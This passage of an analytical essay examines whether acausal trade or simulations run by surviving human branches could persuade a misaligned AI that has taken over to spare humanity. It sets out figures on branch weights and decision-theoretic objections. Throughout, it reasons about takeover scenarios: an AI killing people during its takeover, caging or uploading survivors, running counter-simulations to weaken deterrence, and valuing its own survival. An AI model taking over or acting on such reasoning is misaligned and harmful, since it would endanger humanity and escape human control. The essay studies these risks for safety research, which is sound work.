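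For an AI that values planets linearly, the number of simulations makes no difference if the total number of planets given is fixed. Suppose each surviving branch runs *N* simulations and gives the AI *s* planets in each. The odds that the AI is in a simulation are then *p* × *N* to *q*, so it should accept when *p* × *N* × *s* is more than *q* × *c*. *N* × *s* is the total, *x*, so a million simulations at ten planets each are worth as much to the AI as one simulation at ten million.

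The two versions differ in which AIs would accept them. An AI that follows causal decision theory will refuse the plain trade, just as it would defect against its own copy, because sparing Earth doesn't cause survivors in another branch to give it anything. The same AI can accept the simulation version as long as it is unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it is in one, its good behaviour will cause the people outside to hand over ten planets.

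Soares argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations add nothing to the scheme. An AI that cares about the universe as a whole has no reason to take them into account. An AI that cares about its own experiences, added up over all its copies, would regard the scheme as a threat, since the survivors would have no reason to make those copies if it were the sort of AI that refused. He argued that sensible agents ignore threats. Greenblatt added that an AI this easily moved by simulations could be manipulated by anyone able to run them. Human survivors would have to compete with many others for influence over it and couldn't expect favourable terms.

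Matolcsi accepted much of this. He now agrees that survivors don't need simulations to influence an AI that reasons acausally, but he still proposes them for AIs that don't. The first AI to take over might follow causal decision theory, as he thinks many people do, or might be swayed by the odds that it is in a simulation. Simulations would probably take few resources compared with the planets, so survivors might as well run them. He also thinks there is about an even chance that survivors would need simulations anyway, to find out what the AIs in failed branches want and which of them would spare people.

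Matolcsi had also hoped for much more from an AI that only wants to survive or to finish some limited task. The survivors would guarantee its future if it built an AI that shared human goals and handed power to it. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the humans, and at most 25% if it did neither. After Greenblatt's objection about rival simulators, Matolcsi agreed that this probably wouldn't work, because others could make the same AI similar offers and it can only hand over the world once.

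### How small a share would be enough

Greenblatt claims only that almost any motive to keep people alive could be enough, not that this particular trade will happen. His reason is that keeping people alive would take very little. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. The motive might be a slight preference left over from training. It might also come from acausal trade, or from aliens whom the AI expects to meet and trade with in the ordinary way.

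He gave rough figures for the last of these in the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal. Suppose that creatures who evolved naturally, human or not, end up in control of 1% of everything, and that they use a millionth of their share to save others like themselves from their AIs. That is one part in 100 million of everything. If keeping people alive takes less than a billionth, this is at least ten times what is needed, but it would barely be enough for a full year's delay if aliens are nearby.

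Including aliens makes the argument depend less on how many human civilisations survive, but it also weakens the reason to expect help, since aliens have no friends or relatives on Earth. They might help out of kindness, or as a kind of insurance in case they had been the ones to fail. Even if they have enough resources to help, it is a separate question whether their choices could depend on ours.

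In return for a very small share of resources, an AI might provide something that few people would call safety. It could boil the oceans and keep the remaining people in a shelter. Keeping everyone as uploads might take only a trillionth of its resources, so an AI with a slight motive could settle for that. Matolcsi suggests offering ten planets for leaving people alone and two for uploading them, partly to make uploading less attractive to the AI.

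### AIs with many different goals

Survivors may not know what the AIs in failed branches want. Soares points out that some will want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and that survivors will have trouble working out exactly what killed their counterparts. A commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possible AIs, and no universe has enough planets to give one to each.

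Matolcsi answers that no single branch has to pay every kind of AI. The survivors in each branch can use a quantum random event to choose one kind and pay only that kind. If there are a hundred equally common kinds, each takes over in a hundredth of the failed branches and is paid in a hundredth of the surviving ones. Both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor, so the price stays the same.

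This works only if survivors choose each kind of AI about as often as it occurs. Soares at first thought they would fall hopelessly short. He compared the task to describing gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Survivors would similarly give most of their planets to AIs that are plausible but almost never occur. Each bit of excess uncertainty doubles the number of planets needed, so fifty bits would raise it from nine to about ten million billion. Soares thought a thousand bits was a reasonable guess, which would require far more planets than a universe could supply.

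He later withdrew this argument. He and Matolcsi had agreed to bet $100 on the question, and while they were settling the terms, Matolcsi convinced him that survivors wouldn't have to invent their samples. They could watch for an alien species in their own territory that was about to launch an unaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI. It would be a real product of evolution and history, and its counterparts elsewhere could not easily tell themselves apart from it.

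But Soares thinks this example also makes the simulation pointless. The survivors could arrive openly, buy the AI's makers for one star and add a second, rather than hide and then give two stars to an AI that gave up one. An AI that expected such buyers would keep a stored copy of its makers to sell.

### Other bidders

Soares thinks the most likely buyers of human minds are nearby aliens, who may want them for their own reasons, though some would be kind. He had earlier implied that a negligible share would pay because they felt bound by a bargain. He has since conceded that the share isn't negligible, but he still thinks a strange outcome is more likely than a nice one. Matolcsi wants living people on Earth rather than copies on a disk, so even a sale to generous aliens might not achieve that.

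Distant AIs can bid as well. In one of Soares's examples, an AI in another failed branch offers to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the local AI will turn one into staples. If the rival will take any number of planets at that rate, the local AI gives up two planets of paperclips for every planet it keeps for humans, and the number of planets needed to buy Earth's safety rises from nine to eighteen. If the rival wants only a few, the local AI can make the staples on other planets, since only the humans want Earth in particular.

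Matolcsi expects few rivals to value Earth as highly as humans do, since few of them already have something here to protect. An AI that values planets linearly would have no reason to offer more for Earth than for any other planet. This argument seems right for distant AIs but weaker for aliens who want human minds. Greenblatt suggests that bids for minds needn't exclude one another, because anyone who has an upload can copy it with very few resources.

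### Counter-simulation

An AI that has defeated humanity could also run simulations. Nelson listed this as a weakness in December 2007, on the same page as *Adam Elga on deterrence*, noting that an AI that reasoned roughly as evidential decision theory recommends might choose to simulate itself many times. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that, after wiping out humanity, the AI could simulate many young AIs in its own former position and let them do as they please. A young AI would then have less reason to think that humans are watching.

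The AI has the advantage in such a contest because it controls more branches. If the surviving branches have a total weight of 0.1 and the AI's have 0.9, the AI can match 900 simulations in each surviving branch by running 100 in each of its own.

If the AI values planets linearly, however, these extra simulations don't change the comparison between *p* × *x* and *q* × *c*, because they only add situations in which sparing the humans neither gains nor loses a real planet. To change its younger self's mind, the AI would have to offer simulated AIs more for killing people than humans offer for sparing them. Matolcsi doubts that it would, since it would be using a lot of resources to gain one planet. The commenter also doubted that an arms race would happen. He thought a sensible AI would consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips it could get, and would leave the weaker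 side a share roughly in proportion to that side's chance of winning. He was less sure that such a share would keep humanity alive for a billion years instead of one.

Counter-simulation is more troubling if the AI cares about its own survival. It could conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times and grant every copy eternal life. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still thinks such an AI would spare Earth, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so and would improve its chances in any simulation that humans are running. But he is less confident that it would hand over the universe.

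### Survivors with better things to do

Survivors might have the resources for the deal and still not want it. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones. If so, humans would do better to keep their planets than to trade them for a foothold elsewhere.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors needn't all agree. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, eighty of them would own one part in 100 million. Even if most people cared only about the total amount of happiness, a small minority who wanted to save Earth in other branches could use their own share to do so.

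The minority also has to keep wanting to honour the promise. People who fear that an AI will kill their children would gladly promise ten planets to prevent it, but a million years later, with everyone safe, they may feel differently. Matolcsi wants to bind his future self for this reason. One commenter compared him to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and said the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thought the comparison helped his case, since a rich adult might well spend one part in 100 million on action figures to keep a solemn promise. The commenter replied that this share would seem larger to people in the far future, because a second fortune adds little to a rich person's life today, but people who want to fill the universe with happy lives can always use another planet.

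In the end Matolcsi made a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless a serious new objection turns up.

Several commenters asked why survivors should give an AI anything when they could recreate the dead in their own universe, by simulating worlds like ours and bringing out people who are about to die. Survivors could then save people without giving anything to the AI or relying on it to cooperate. Matolcsi prefers the trade because he wants the original Earth to carry on, with the people he knows still living on it. He concedes that this wish may not be fully coherent, but says it has far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions. For survivors who don't share the wish, *v* falls to about the value of an ordinary planet, so they have no reason to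 trade.

The trade also spreads the benefits of success without replacing it, because the resources survivors can offer depend on how many branches survive. One commenter called the trade a multiplier on our success that doesn't change which worlds are better than others. Reducing the chance of a takeover would increase those resources, and if every branch failed, there would be no survivors to make the trade.

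### Whether an AI would accept, and who would still die

Favourable terms don't help if the AI never considers the offer. Matolcsi can imagine an AI that dismisses simulators it has never seen. He suspects that such an unreflective AI would struggle to take over the world, but notes that some very shrewd politicians would never take an argument like his seriously either. Neither he nor Greenblatt offers evidence from tests on real AI systems. Greenblatt lists acausal trade and anthropic capture among an AI's possible motives for sparing people, but says it isn't obvious that an AI would care about any of them.

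Timing is another difficulty. Most of the sacrifice involved in sparing people comes during the takeover and just after it, when the AI may not yet be good at predicting what distant survivors will do. If the survivors know that its early decisions don't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward those decisions.

Greenblatt lists three kinds of AI for which a small motive to keep people alive wouldn't be enough. One is so impatient that it would lose more than a millionth of what it wants if it were delayed by a month. Another is racing rival AIs and would lose a large share by pausing. The third is slightly in favour of keeping people alive but never gets round to it, much as people and organisations rarely get round to easy, minor tasks unrelated to their main work.

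Even an AI that wanted the ten planets might kill many people during its takeover. At that stage it is competing for the whole universe, so a slightly better chance of winning is worth far more to it than ten planets. Matolcsi expects that it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 70% chance that they have such a motive and it is strong enough to stop their industry from killing everyone. After accounting for deaths from the takeover itself and the possibility that an AI actively wants people dead, he puts the chance of extinction at 25% and expects about half of all people to die.

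His 85% covers every source of motivation, including the AI's own preferences, so we can infer little from it about acausal trade in particular. A reader who accepted the general reasoning estimated a chance of about 1% that an AI would spare people because of a trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% that it would do so because of a trade with aliens, whether acausal or face to face.

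## The case that logical facts have already settled the outcome

Soares accepts most of the reasoning behind this trade. As a logical decision theorist, he agrees that survivors could in principle offer an AI in another branch something in return for sparing its makers, but he doubts that they would have enough to offer. In remarks that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he warns that someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of survival shouldn't conclude that 20% of branches survive. He guesses that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that either nearly all the branches that start from the present end well or nearly all end badly, though nobody knows which.

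### Two ways of being 50% sure

Suppose a machine may destroy the world tomorrow. In one version, it goes off if a particular atom decays, which has a 50% chance of happening. In another, it goes off if the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is odd. Nobody has calculated that digit, so a sensible person is 50% confident of survival in both versions. But the world survives the first machine in half of the quantum branches, whereas the digit is the same in every branch, so the world survives the second machine in all of them or none. If the digit is odd, no branch has survivors who could offer anything in exchange for a rescue.

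Soares thinks the danger from AI is more like the second machine. The facts of computer science may allow people to muddle their way to a safe AI, or they may make the task far too hard for our civilisation. These are largely logical facts, since they concern what certain programs do when run. A person who can't tell which is true may well be 50% confident of survival. Soares is also unsure about some facts that aren't logical, such as how readily people respond to arguments and how sensibly governments act. Branches that separated recently share those facts too.

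In the following example, the two hypotheses about computer science are equally likely.

| | Safe AI is easy | Safe AI is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of surviving branches | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Weight of failed branches | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Stars that survivors must pay for each star an AI gives up | Almost none | About 10³⁰ |

The overall chance of survival is 0.5 × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is exactly one half. If safe AI is easy, the survivors could trade for almost anything, but hardly anyone needs their help. If it is hard, nearly everyone needs help, and a civilisation that fails has almost no surviving twin to provide it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat one half as the survivors' branch weight and expect them to get a star in exchange for little more than one star. Survivors in the easy world could help civilisations in the hard world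 only if it makes sense to bargain across logical hypotheses, including false ones.

Few people would hold views this stark. Suppose someone gives 45% to each of these hypotheses and the remaining 10% to a third, on which half the branches survive. Her overall chance of survival is still 50%. But if her branch doesn't survive, there is a 90% chance that she is in the hard world, where the survivors can't pay, and only a 10% chance that she is in the world where they can. She therefore needs to know how much of her credence belongs to hypotheses on which the outcome is reasonably close, and she can't work that out from her overall credence in survival.

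### How few survivors are too few

Soares illustrated the problem by supposing that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. Each coincidence halves the survivors' weight, leaving them with 2⁻⁷⁵. Scientific American's *Has Anyone Ever Flipped Heads 76 Times in a Row?* puts the number of possible results of 76 coin flips at about 7.5 × 10²², only one of which is all heads. For 75 flips, the number is half that, about 3.8 × 10²². By the trade inequality, the survivors must therefore give up about 3.8 × 10²² stars for each star that an AI gives up. Soares takes this to be roughly all the stars they could ever reach, so at any lower weight they couldn't get even one star in exchange for a whole universe.

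Ord's figures for the galaxies lost through delay provide a check on this. If three galaxies are one part in five billion of those we can reach, then about 15 billion are reachable. With 100 billion stars in each, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ stars, or slightly more than 2⁷⁰. Soares's figure would require about 2.5 trillion stars per galaxy. The threshold is therefore nearer 2⁻⁷⁰ than 2⁻⁷⁵, which is about 25 times worse for the survivors. But the difference is only five coincidences, which matters little if the real number might be 20 or 1,000.

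What the AI would give up matters more. The threshold is much higher for an AI that would lose time as well as a star.

| What the AI gives up | Smallest survivors' weight that could pay for it |
|---|---|
| One star | 2⁻⁷⁰ |
| One month, no aliens | 2⁻³⁶ |
| One year, no aliens | 2⁻³² |
| One year, with aliens nearby | 2⁻²⁷ |

As a very rough rule, Soares suggests that the number of coincidences a doomed civilisation would need should be about the number of bits it takes to specify a safe AI, given what people already know. If people are missing 100 bits of the design, their probability of guessing it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

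This rule seems to hold only if the design itself has to come from luck. Luck could instead give researchers twenty more years, or produce an unusually gifted generation of them, and they could then work out the design in the ordinary way. The weights of separate routes to success also add up. A thousand routes that each need their own 75 coincidences have a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁵, which is enough to trade for a star.

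### Recent branches and old ones

The survivors' weight also depends on when their branches separated from those that failed. The people who care most about the dead are probably those who were the same people until a moment ago. But a branch that separates when the takeover is already under way has almost no chance of ending differently, so there are hardly any such survivors. Branches that separated many generations ago, and alien species that never shared our history, may survive much more often. But they have enormously many lost populations to care about, and less reason to care about ours. Soares thinks that looking to more distant survivors just replaces the problem of scarcity with the problem of diluted concern, and that the cases in between have some of both.

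People can be very strict about who counts as themselves. Soares once watched a friend toss a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat. The friend lost, and was sad that the treat would go to a different person in another branch.

He doesn't know when it becomes too late for a branch to change course. It might be weeks, months or years before the end, but he doubts it is decades, because small disturbances that far back change which people are born. Even so, he is sceptical that as many as 1% of human branches survive, counting every branch from the past 12,000 years. He suspects that finding a surviving branch would mean going back at least a generation and hoping that changes in the weather led to an unusually capable population.

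Matolcsi sees no reason to start counting from the present, and would instead count from 200 years ago or include any human civilisation roughly like ours. His argument only requires a successful civilisation to be similar enough to ours that his writing down the proposal is evidence that somebody there would carry out something like it.

He also answers the worry that old branches of survivors have too many failed branches to care for. There are also a great many of these survivors, and only the ratio of failed branches to surviving ones matters. If one branch in a million survives, the survivors would have to give up about a million planets for each Earth.

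Weaker feelings needn't prevent the trade either, as long as survivors still value a lost Earth more than whatever the AI gives up for it. Greenblatt guesses that people would care at most ten times less about branches that separated 35 years ago than about ones that separated recently. Many people over 50 would exist in both branches and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. If survivors from a recent branch would value Earth as much as a thousand planets, those from an older branch would still value it as much as a hundred, far more than the one planet the AI would lose. Going back a generation could also easily increase the survivors' weight by a factor of billions, which seems to far outweigh a tenfold drop in how much they care.

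Soares also considered survivors who separated so long ago that they have no ties to anyone here. In his example, one branch in a billion contains a much wiser civilisation that nearly always survives. It could flip 30 quantum coins to pick one of a billion dead civilisations, then spend a millionth of its universe on that one. Each dead civilisation would get the equivalent of at least a quintillionth of a universe, or about 1,500 stars. His main objection, the argument about gas in a box, was that the wise civilisation couldn't tell which civilisations had really lived and died. He later withdrew it. He could still say that such survivors would rather help populations closer to their own, but that wouldn't show that they lack the resources to help.

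### Accidents that change history

Matolcsi doubts that the survivors' weight is as low as 2⁻⁷⁵, even if their branches separated only five years before the end. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he suggests that a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the development of computer chips. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador might be persuaded to legalise designer-baby experiments, which might work. Events like these change how much time people have and who works on the problem, even though the facts of computer science stay the same.

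The total stays below 2⁻⁷⁵ only if every such route fails almost every time. Suppose a helpful accident happens in only one branch in a million, and only one in a million of those branches then succeeds. The survivors' weight would be one in a trillion, or about 2⁻⁴⁰, and they could get a star in exchange for less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

Soares replied that a ratio of around 2⁷⁵ between failed and surviving branches wouldn't be all that shocking, because it would only mean that a handful of chance seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm couldn't have reversed the result. This makes the claim easier to imagine, but it isn't much of a reason to believe it. The same could be said of a ratio of a trillion to one, at which giving up a star would be easy.

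### Would safety work be pointless?

Matolcsi also argued that if the outcome is this overdetermined, Soares should stop working on AI safety and raise money for mosquito nets. He points out that luck affects how much work people do. In any year, there is some chance (he thinks at least 0.1%) that a person as important to the field as Soares will die, fall seriously ill or lose their career to a scandal. Smaller misfortunes keep people from working for weeks or months. He estimates that after a year, the luckiest tenth of branches would contain at least a hundredth of a year more work by such people than a typical branch.

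If the survivors' total weight is at most 2⁻⁷⁵, the luckiest tenth of branches can't survive at more than ten times that rate, or about 2⁻⁷². So the extra work in those branches can't have improved the chance of survival by more than that. Matolcsi concludes that a year of Soares's work could reduce the risk by at most about 2⁻⁶², or one chance in five billion billion. He allows that this might still be worthwhile because so much is at stake. But if the survivors' weight were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, he thinks Soares would do more good by fighting malaria.

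Soares asked in return whether someone in a deterministic universe who didn't know whether they would live or die should give up because the answer was already fixed. He agreed that his choices matter only in worlds where survival depends on them, and said he acts for the sake of those worlds. Another commenter compared safety work to voting, which can be worth doing even if no single vote changes the result.

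Soares's answer seems right but incomplete. Matolcsi's limit applies to a world in which nearly every branch fails. The person with three hypotheses, who gives a 10% chance to the outcome being close, can work for the sake of that 10% without believing that her work would help in the other 90%. But if the outcome is close, there are also enough survivors to provide the resources for a rescue. Anyone who thinks that safety work could make a difference must therefore give some credence to a world in which the survivors have enough resources for the trade. She can still think that if humanity fails, it will probably be in a world where they don't.

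### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt put numbers on the same idea. Suppose Soares is 35 and believes that if he had never existed, the chance of an AI takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion. (Greenblatt thinks someone who believed his effect was far smaller would probably have chosen different work.) Whether Soares was born depended on a single bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago. A similar bit could have produced another person just as useful. So one bit that far back can change the chance of a takeover by at least one in 10 billion, and 75 bits should be able to change it by more.

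Branches that separated only ten years ago can't contain newborn researchers who have already grown up. Greenblatt instead imagines about ten bits that change the weather, or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and works for one extra week. If his whole effect comes from 20 years of work, the extra week is worth

1/52 × 1/20 × 1/10,000,000,000,

or about one chance in 10 trillion. Greenblatt is sure that there are more efficient ways to use the bits, so he regards both figures as minimums.

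The second figure needs a small correction. If the lucky week takes ten bits, it happens in only about one branch in a thousand, so it adds about one part in 10 quadrillion (about 2⁻⁵³) to the survivors' total weight. That is still well above the threshold for a star.

At these weights, survivors could trade for a star but would have trouble trading for a delay. If their weight is one in 10 billion, they would have to give 10 billion of their own stars, about a tenth of a galaxy, for one star. A month's delay would take a sixth of the reachable universe, and a year's delay would take twice the reachable universe, more than they could offer. At one in 10 trillion, a star would take about a hundred galaxies, and even a month's delay would take far more than the reachable universe. Greenblatt himself calls one in 10 billion "rough from a trade perspective".

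He also admits that he has averaged over logical facts, which is a more serious problem. Soares's work could be very useful or useless, depending on the facts about AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his work reduces the risk by one in 100 million and a 99% chance that it does nothing. The average is one in 10 billion, as in Greenblatt's argument. But the facts are the same in every branch, so the true figure is either one in 100 million everywhere or zero everywhere. If it is zero, an extra researcher produces no survivors.

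This is the same mistake as inferring the survivors' weight from a 50% chance of survival. Greenblatt thought his argument was still roughly right but wasn't sure how to repair it, and he said he was very unsure how much difference a quantum bit makes. Given his numbers, someone who expects to make a difference can't be confident that the survivors' weight is below 2⁻⁷⁰ on every plausible hypothesis, but the weight could still be that low in the worlds where people actually die.

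### Whom the figure was about

Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. Soares had written about branches that separate at the "last minute", which Matolcsi at first took to mean the last 60 seconds. Soares meant whatever timescale Matolcsi had in mind.

He later clarified that when he called survival obviously less likely than 2⁻⁷⁵, he was thinking of people who have already seen the skies darken and heard the AI's self-replicating factories approaching, not people alive in 2024, when he was writing. He had chosen an extreme case that he thought nobody would dispute, and wanted to work backwards from it. The number 2⁻⁷⁵ was only the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not an estimate of anyone's chances, even those of the people in his extreme case.

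He was much less definite about other starting points. He thought that choosing the outcomes of 75 quantum events from 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save a doomed Earth. For a start in 2024, his best guess was that it would take more than 75. But he hadn't thought about this in detail, expected that a good argument could change his mind, and said the question wasn't crucial to his view.

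Soares's argument is therefore strong against rescue by people who shared our history until just before the takeover, but much weaker against rescue by people who shared it until a few decades ago. The trade needs only the second group. A person of 60 who dies in a takeover could have counterparts in branches that separated 50 years earlier, who would remember the same parents and the same first years at school.

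### Spreading the risk

If the main danger is that every branch makes the same mistake, people could try to make the branches less alike. In May 2025 a LessWrong contributor proposed that civilisations choose their strategies at random, so that some succeed whatever the logical facts are. For example, people could agree to draw a random number on a certain date and, if it came out above the 95th percentile, do what the most pessimistic AI researchers recommend, with less arguing and more urgency. The few civilisations that chose correctly could then rescue the rest.

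Suppose exactly one of two strategies works, and the facts of computer science determine which. People think strategy A has a 60% chance of working and strategy B has a 40% chance. The table gives the share of branches that survive.

| | If A works | If B works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every branch follows A | 100% | 0 | 60% |
| One branch in 20 follows B | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| One branch in a million follows B | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 59.99998% |

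If every branch follows A, there is a 40% chance that nobody survives anywhere. If one branch in 20 follows B instead, the average chance of survival falls by one percentage point, but some branches survive whether or not A works. If A fails, the survivors have a weight of 5% and can save an Earth in exchange for 19 planets.

The draw could be much more lopsided than one in 20. Twenty flips of a quantum coin are enough to make only about one branch in a million follow B. The average loss is then negligible, and the survivors can still trade about a million planets for an Earth. Even if the AI cares about a year's delay and aliens are nearby, the survivors would need to trade only about 1% of their universe. They would have the motive to help as well as the resources, because they and the dead were the same people until the day of the draw.

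Someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness has a reason to refuse to randomise, since doing so always lowers the average a little. Randomising appeals more to people who think it especially important that somebody survives, or who want to save Earth wherever it fails.

Turchin and Yampolskiy give an older, less encouraging version of the idea in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They suggest that we may see no sign of aliens because every civilisation follows what looks like the most sensible strategy and is destroyed by it. They compare this to a puzzle in which Death has perfectly predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in whichever city you choose. Tossing a coin that Death can't predict gives you a 50% chance of survival.

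A civilisation could also choose at random which technologies to develop and which to abandon. But Turchin and Yampolskiy don't expect this to work often. If it saved one civilisation in ten, and a hundred had reached our level, we should be able to see about ten of them. They suggest that if a hundred civilisations have died, ours should make about seven random yes-or-no choices, which would give it at best about a 1% chance of surviving. And if everyone tried this, most would die because they had abandoned a good strategy for a random one. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore propose tossing a coin first to decide whether to randomise at all. The lopsided draw described above is a version of this in which the result is almost always to carry on as normal.

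Vladimir Slepnev objected in a comment that randomising isn't always the best response to other people's failures. Suppose an exam asks you to guess what fruit the examiner is thinking of, and you know that an equally clever student took it before you and failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should avoid "apple" rather than pick any fruit at random. This seems right for a civilisation that knows others came before it. But different branches of our own history are all taking the exam at once, and none can see the others' results. If they all reason from "apple" to "pear", they will all give the same answer again, so only a random choice can make their answers differ.

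The random number has to come from a physical source such as a quantum event. A computer program that generates random-looking numbers from a fixed starting point would give the same result in every branch, just as a digit of pi would. Drawing lots among ways of building safe AI also achieves nothing if the problem is so hard that no strategy available to our civilisation would work. The draw could include not building powerful AI at all, an option that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. But governments and companies would then have to stop because of a one-in-a-million draw, even though most of them had thought it safe to continue the day before.

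## The case that distant agents have no influence at all

A causal decision theorist would turn down these rescues regardless of how many branches survive. On her view, she can no more affect what people do in another branch than she can affect last year's weather. If they think as she does, her choice may be evidence about theirs, but it doesn't change what they do.

### The dominance argument

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write causal and evidential decision theory as versions of one formula. Let *K* be a complete description of how the things an agent's act can't influence might be. To value an act, the agent works out how well it would turn out under each possible *K*, multiplies by the probability of that *K*, and adds up the results. The theories differ in which probability she uses: causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability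 of *K*, and evidential decision theory uses the probability of *K* given that she performs the act.

When the player faces her copy, *K* is the copy's choice. Defecting gives the player a better outcome under either *K*, and a causal theorist assigns *K* the same probabilities whether she defects or cooperates, so she defects whatever those probabilities are. This *dominance argument* applies however alike the two players are.

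Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, applies a subtler version of the argument to Newcomb's problem. A friend who has looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever he saw, and the agent knows this before she asks him. Likewise, a friend who could see into the copy's room would always tell the player to defect.

Even opponents feel the force of this argument. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines that the predictor was your great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and died long ago. He left the boxes in the attic, and you can see the thousand dollars through the glass. Carlsmith would still take only one box, but he finds it hard to believe that you should leave the thousand dollars behind.

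The usual objection is that cooperators end up with $3 and defectors with $1. The causal theorist replies that the two groups had different options. A player whose copy cooperates gets $3 if she cooperates and $5 if she defects, so cooperating leaves her with the smaller sum. If her copy defects, she gets nothing by cooperating and $1 by defecting, so defecting is still the better choice.

### What this leaves of the trades

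The argument applies to every trade described so far. The agent who values time gives up half a unit on average by doing her partner a favour, whatever her partner does. An AI that spares Earth loses a planet whether or not survivors elsewhere are making paperclips for it, and those survivors lose their ten planets whether or not the AI spared anyone. The inequality *p* × *x* > *q* × *c* is therefore irrelevant to both sides, because neither can affect what the other gives.

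Simulations can give an AI that follows causal decision theory a reason to behave, but people outside the simulations have to build them and hand over the planets. If those people are also causal decision theorists, they will see that doing this saves nobody in another branch.

A promise made before the branches separate is different, because it can have ordinary effects in all of them. It can leave a record for the AI to find in one branch and bind the survivors to honour it in another. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, is somewhat sympathetic to the view that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind herself like this. An agent who had bound herself to take only one box would do so when the time came, but Schwarz thinks she would be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision. The player could likewise bind herself to cooperate before being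 copied, and both copies would then cooperate.

This works only for branches that separate after the promise. Soares's best guess was that, among branches that separated from 2024 onwards, survivors would be too rare to obtain even one star through trade. No promise made now can influence the better potential partners, such as aliens or humans whose history separated from ours generations ago.

### Supposing that a program does something else

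Logical decision theorists answer that the dominance argument relies on outcomes that can't happen, since no player gets $5 from her exact copy. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that the player controls her own algorithm and therefore her twin's, because they are the same algorithm. She compares her options by imagining that algorithm giving each output in turn.

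The trouble is that it gives only one of them. Consider a very short program that compares what matching players get for cooperating with what they get for defecting:

```
if 3 > 1, output "cooperate"
otherwise, output "defect"
```

Suppose one player's program tests whether 3 > 1, in dollars, and therefore outputs "cooperate". To find out what would happen if it output "defect", we have to suppose something contradictory, and it isn't clear what else to change. For example, if the other player's program makes the same comparison in half-dollars, testing whether 6 > 2, we have to decide whether that result changes too.

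| What changes along with the first program's output | Second program's output | What defecting seems to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Cooperate" | $5 |
| The result of any comparison of the same two sums | "Defect" | $1 |
| Whatever follows by ordinary logic | Both | Any amount |

Logical decision theorists want the second row. They need a rule that selects it and also covers programs less similar than these two. Demski's proof-order model, which holds fixed whatever has a shorter proof, is one attempt.

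Schwarz thinks ordinary mathematics leads to the third row. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, recommended major revisions, and published his criticisms after the journal rejected the paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he gives the example of mathematicians proving that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the player reasons this way, she can prove that defecting would get her $1, or $5, or a round square.

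He has two further worries. First, if the player supposes that the program outputs "defect" but stays certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, she no longer believes what those rules imply, so her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Second, a claim about what a decision procedure outputs isn't tied to any time or place. If we suppose that the procedure gives a different answer in one problem, we need to know whether its answers to other problems stay the same. If they don't, the theory may recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act somewhere else.

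Will MacAskill applies the same objection to the sum 6288 + 1048 in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which the answer isn't 7336, he gets one with radically different laws of physics and perhaps no atoms. Nothing of value would exist there, so imagining that world can't help anyone decide what to do.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Its wiring doesn't determine whether it computes the negative of each sum, with the sign meaning what it means here, or computes what ours does, with the sign's meaning reversed.

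A commenter on LessWrong replied that this doesn't matter, because knowing what one calculator shows tells you what the other will show. The same test works for the player, as long as she hasn't yet worked out her own choice. Suppose she sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, and their programs are written in languages that differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. She assumes that her program outputs "cooperate" and imagines a complete record of the steps that led to that output. The record stays valid if she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, and changing the capitals doesn't affect what the program does. So she can prove that if she cooperates, her twin does too, and the same reasoning works for "defect".

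This seems a good answer for twins. It selects the second row of the table without any measure of how similar two programs are, and the contradiction doesn't arise while both outputs are still open to her. But the proof depends on knowing the twin's program in detail and on the differences being superficial, like the colour of their rooms. An AI that wants paperclips and a civilisation that wants its ancestors back also differ in their goals.

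### Whether the recommendations are any good

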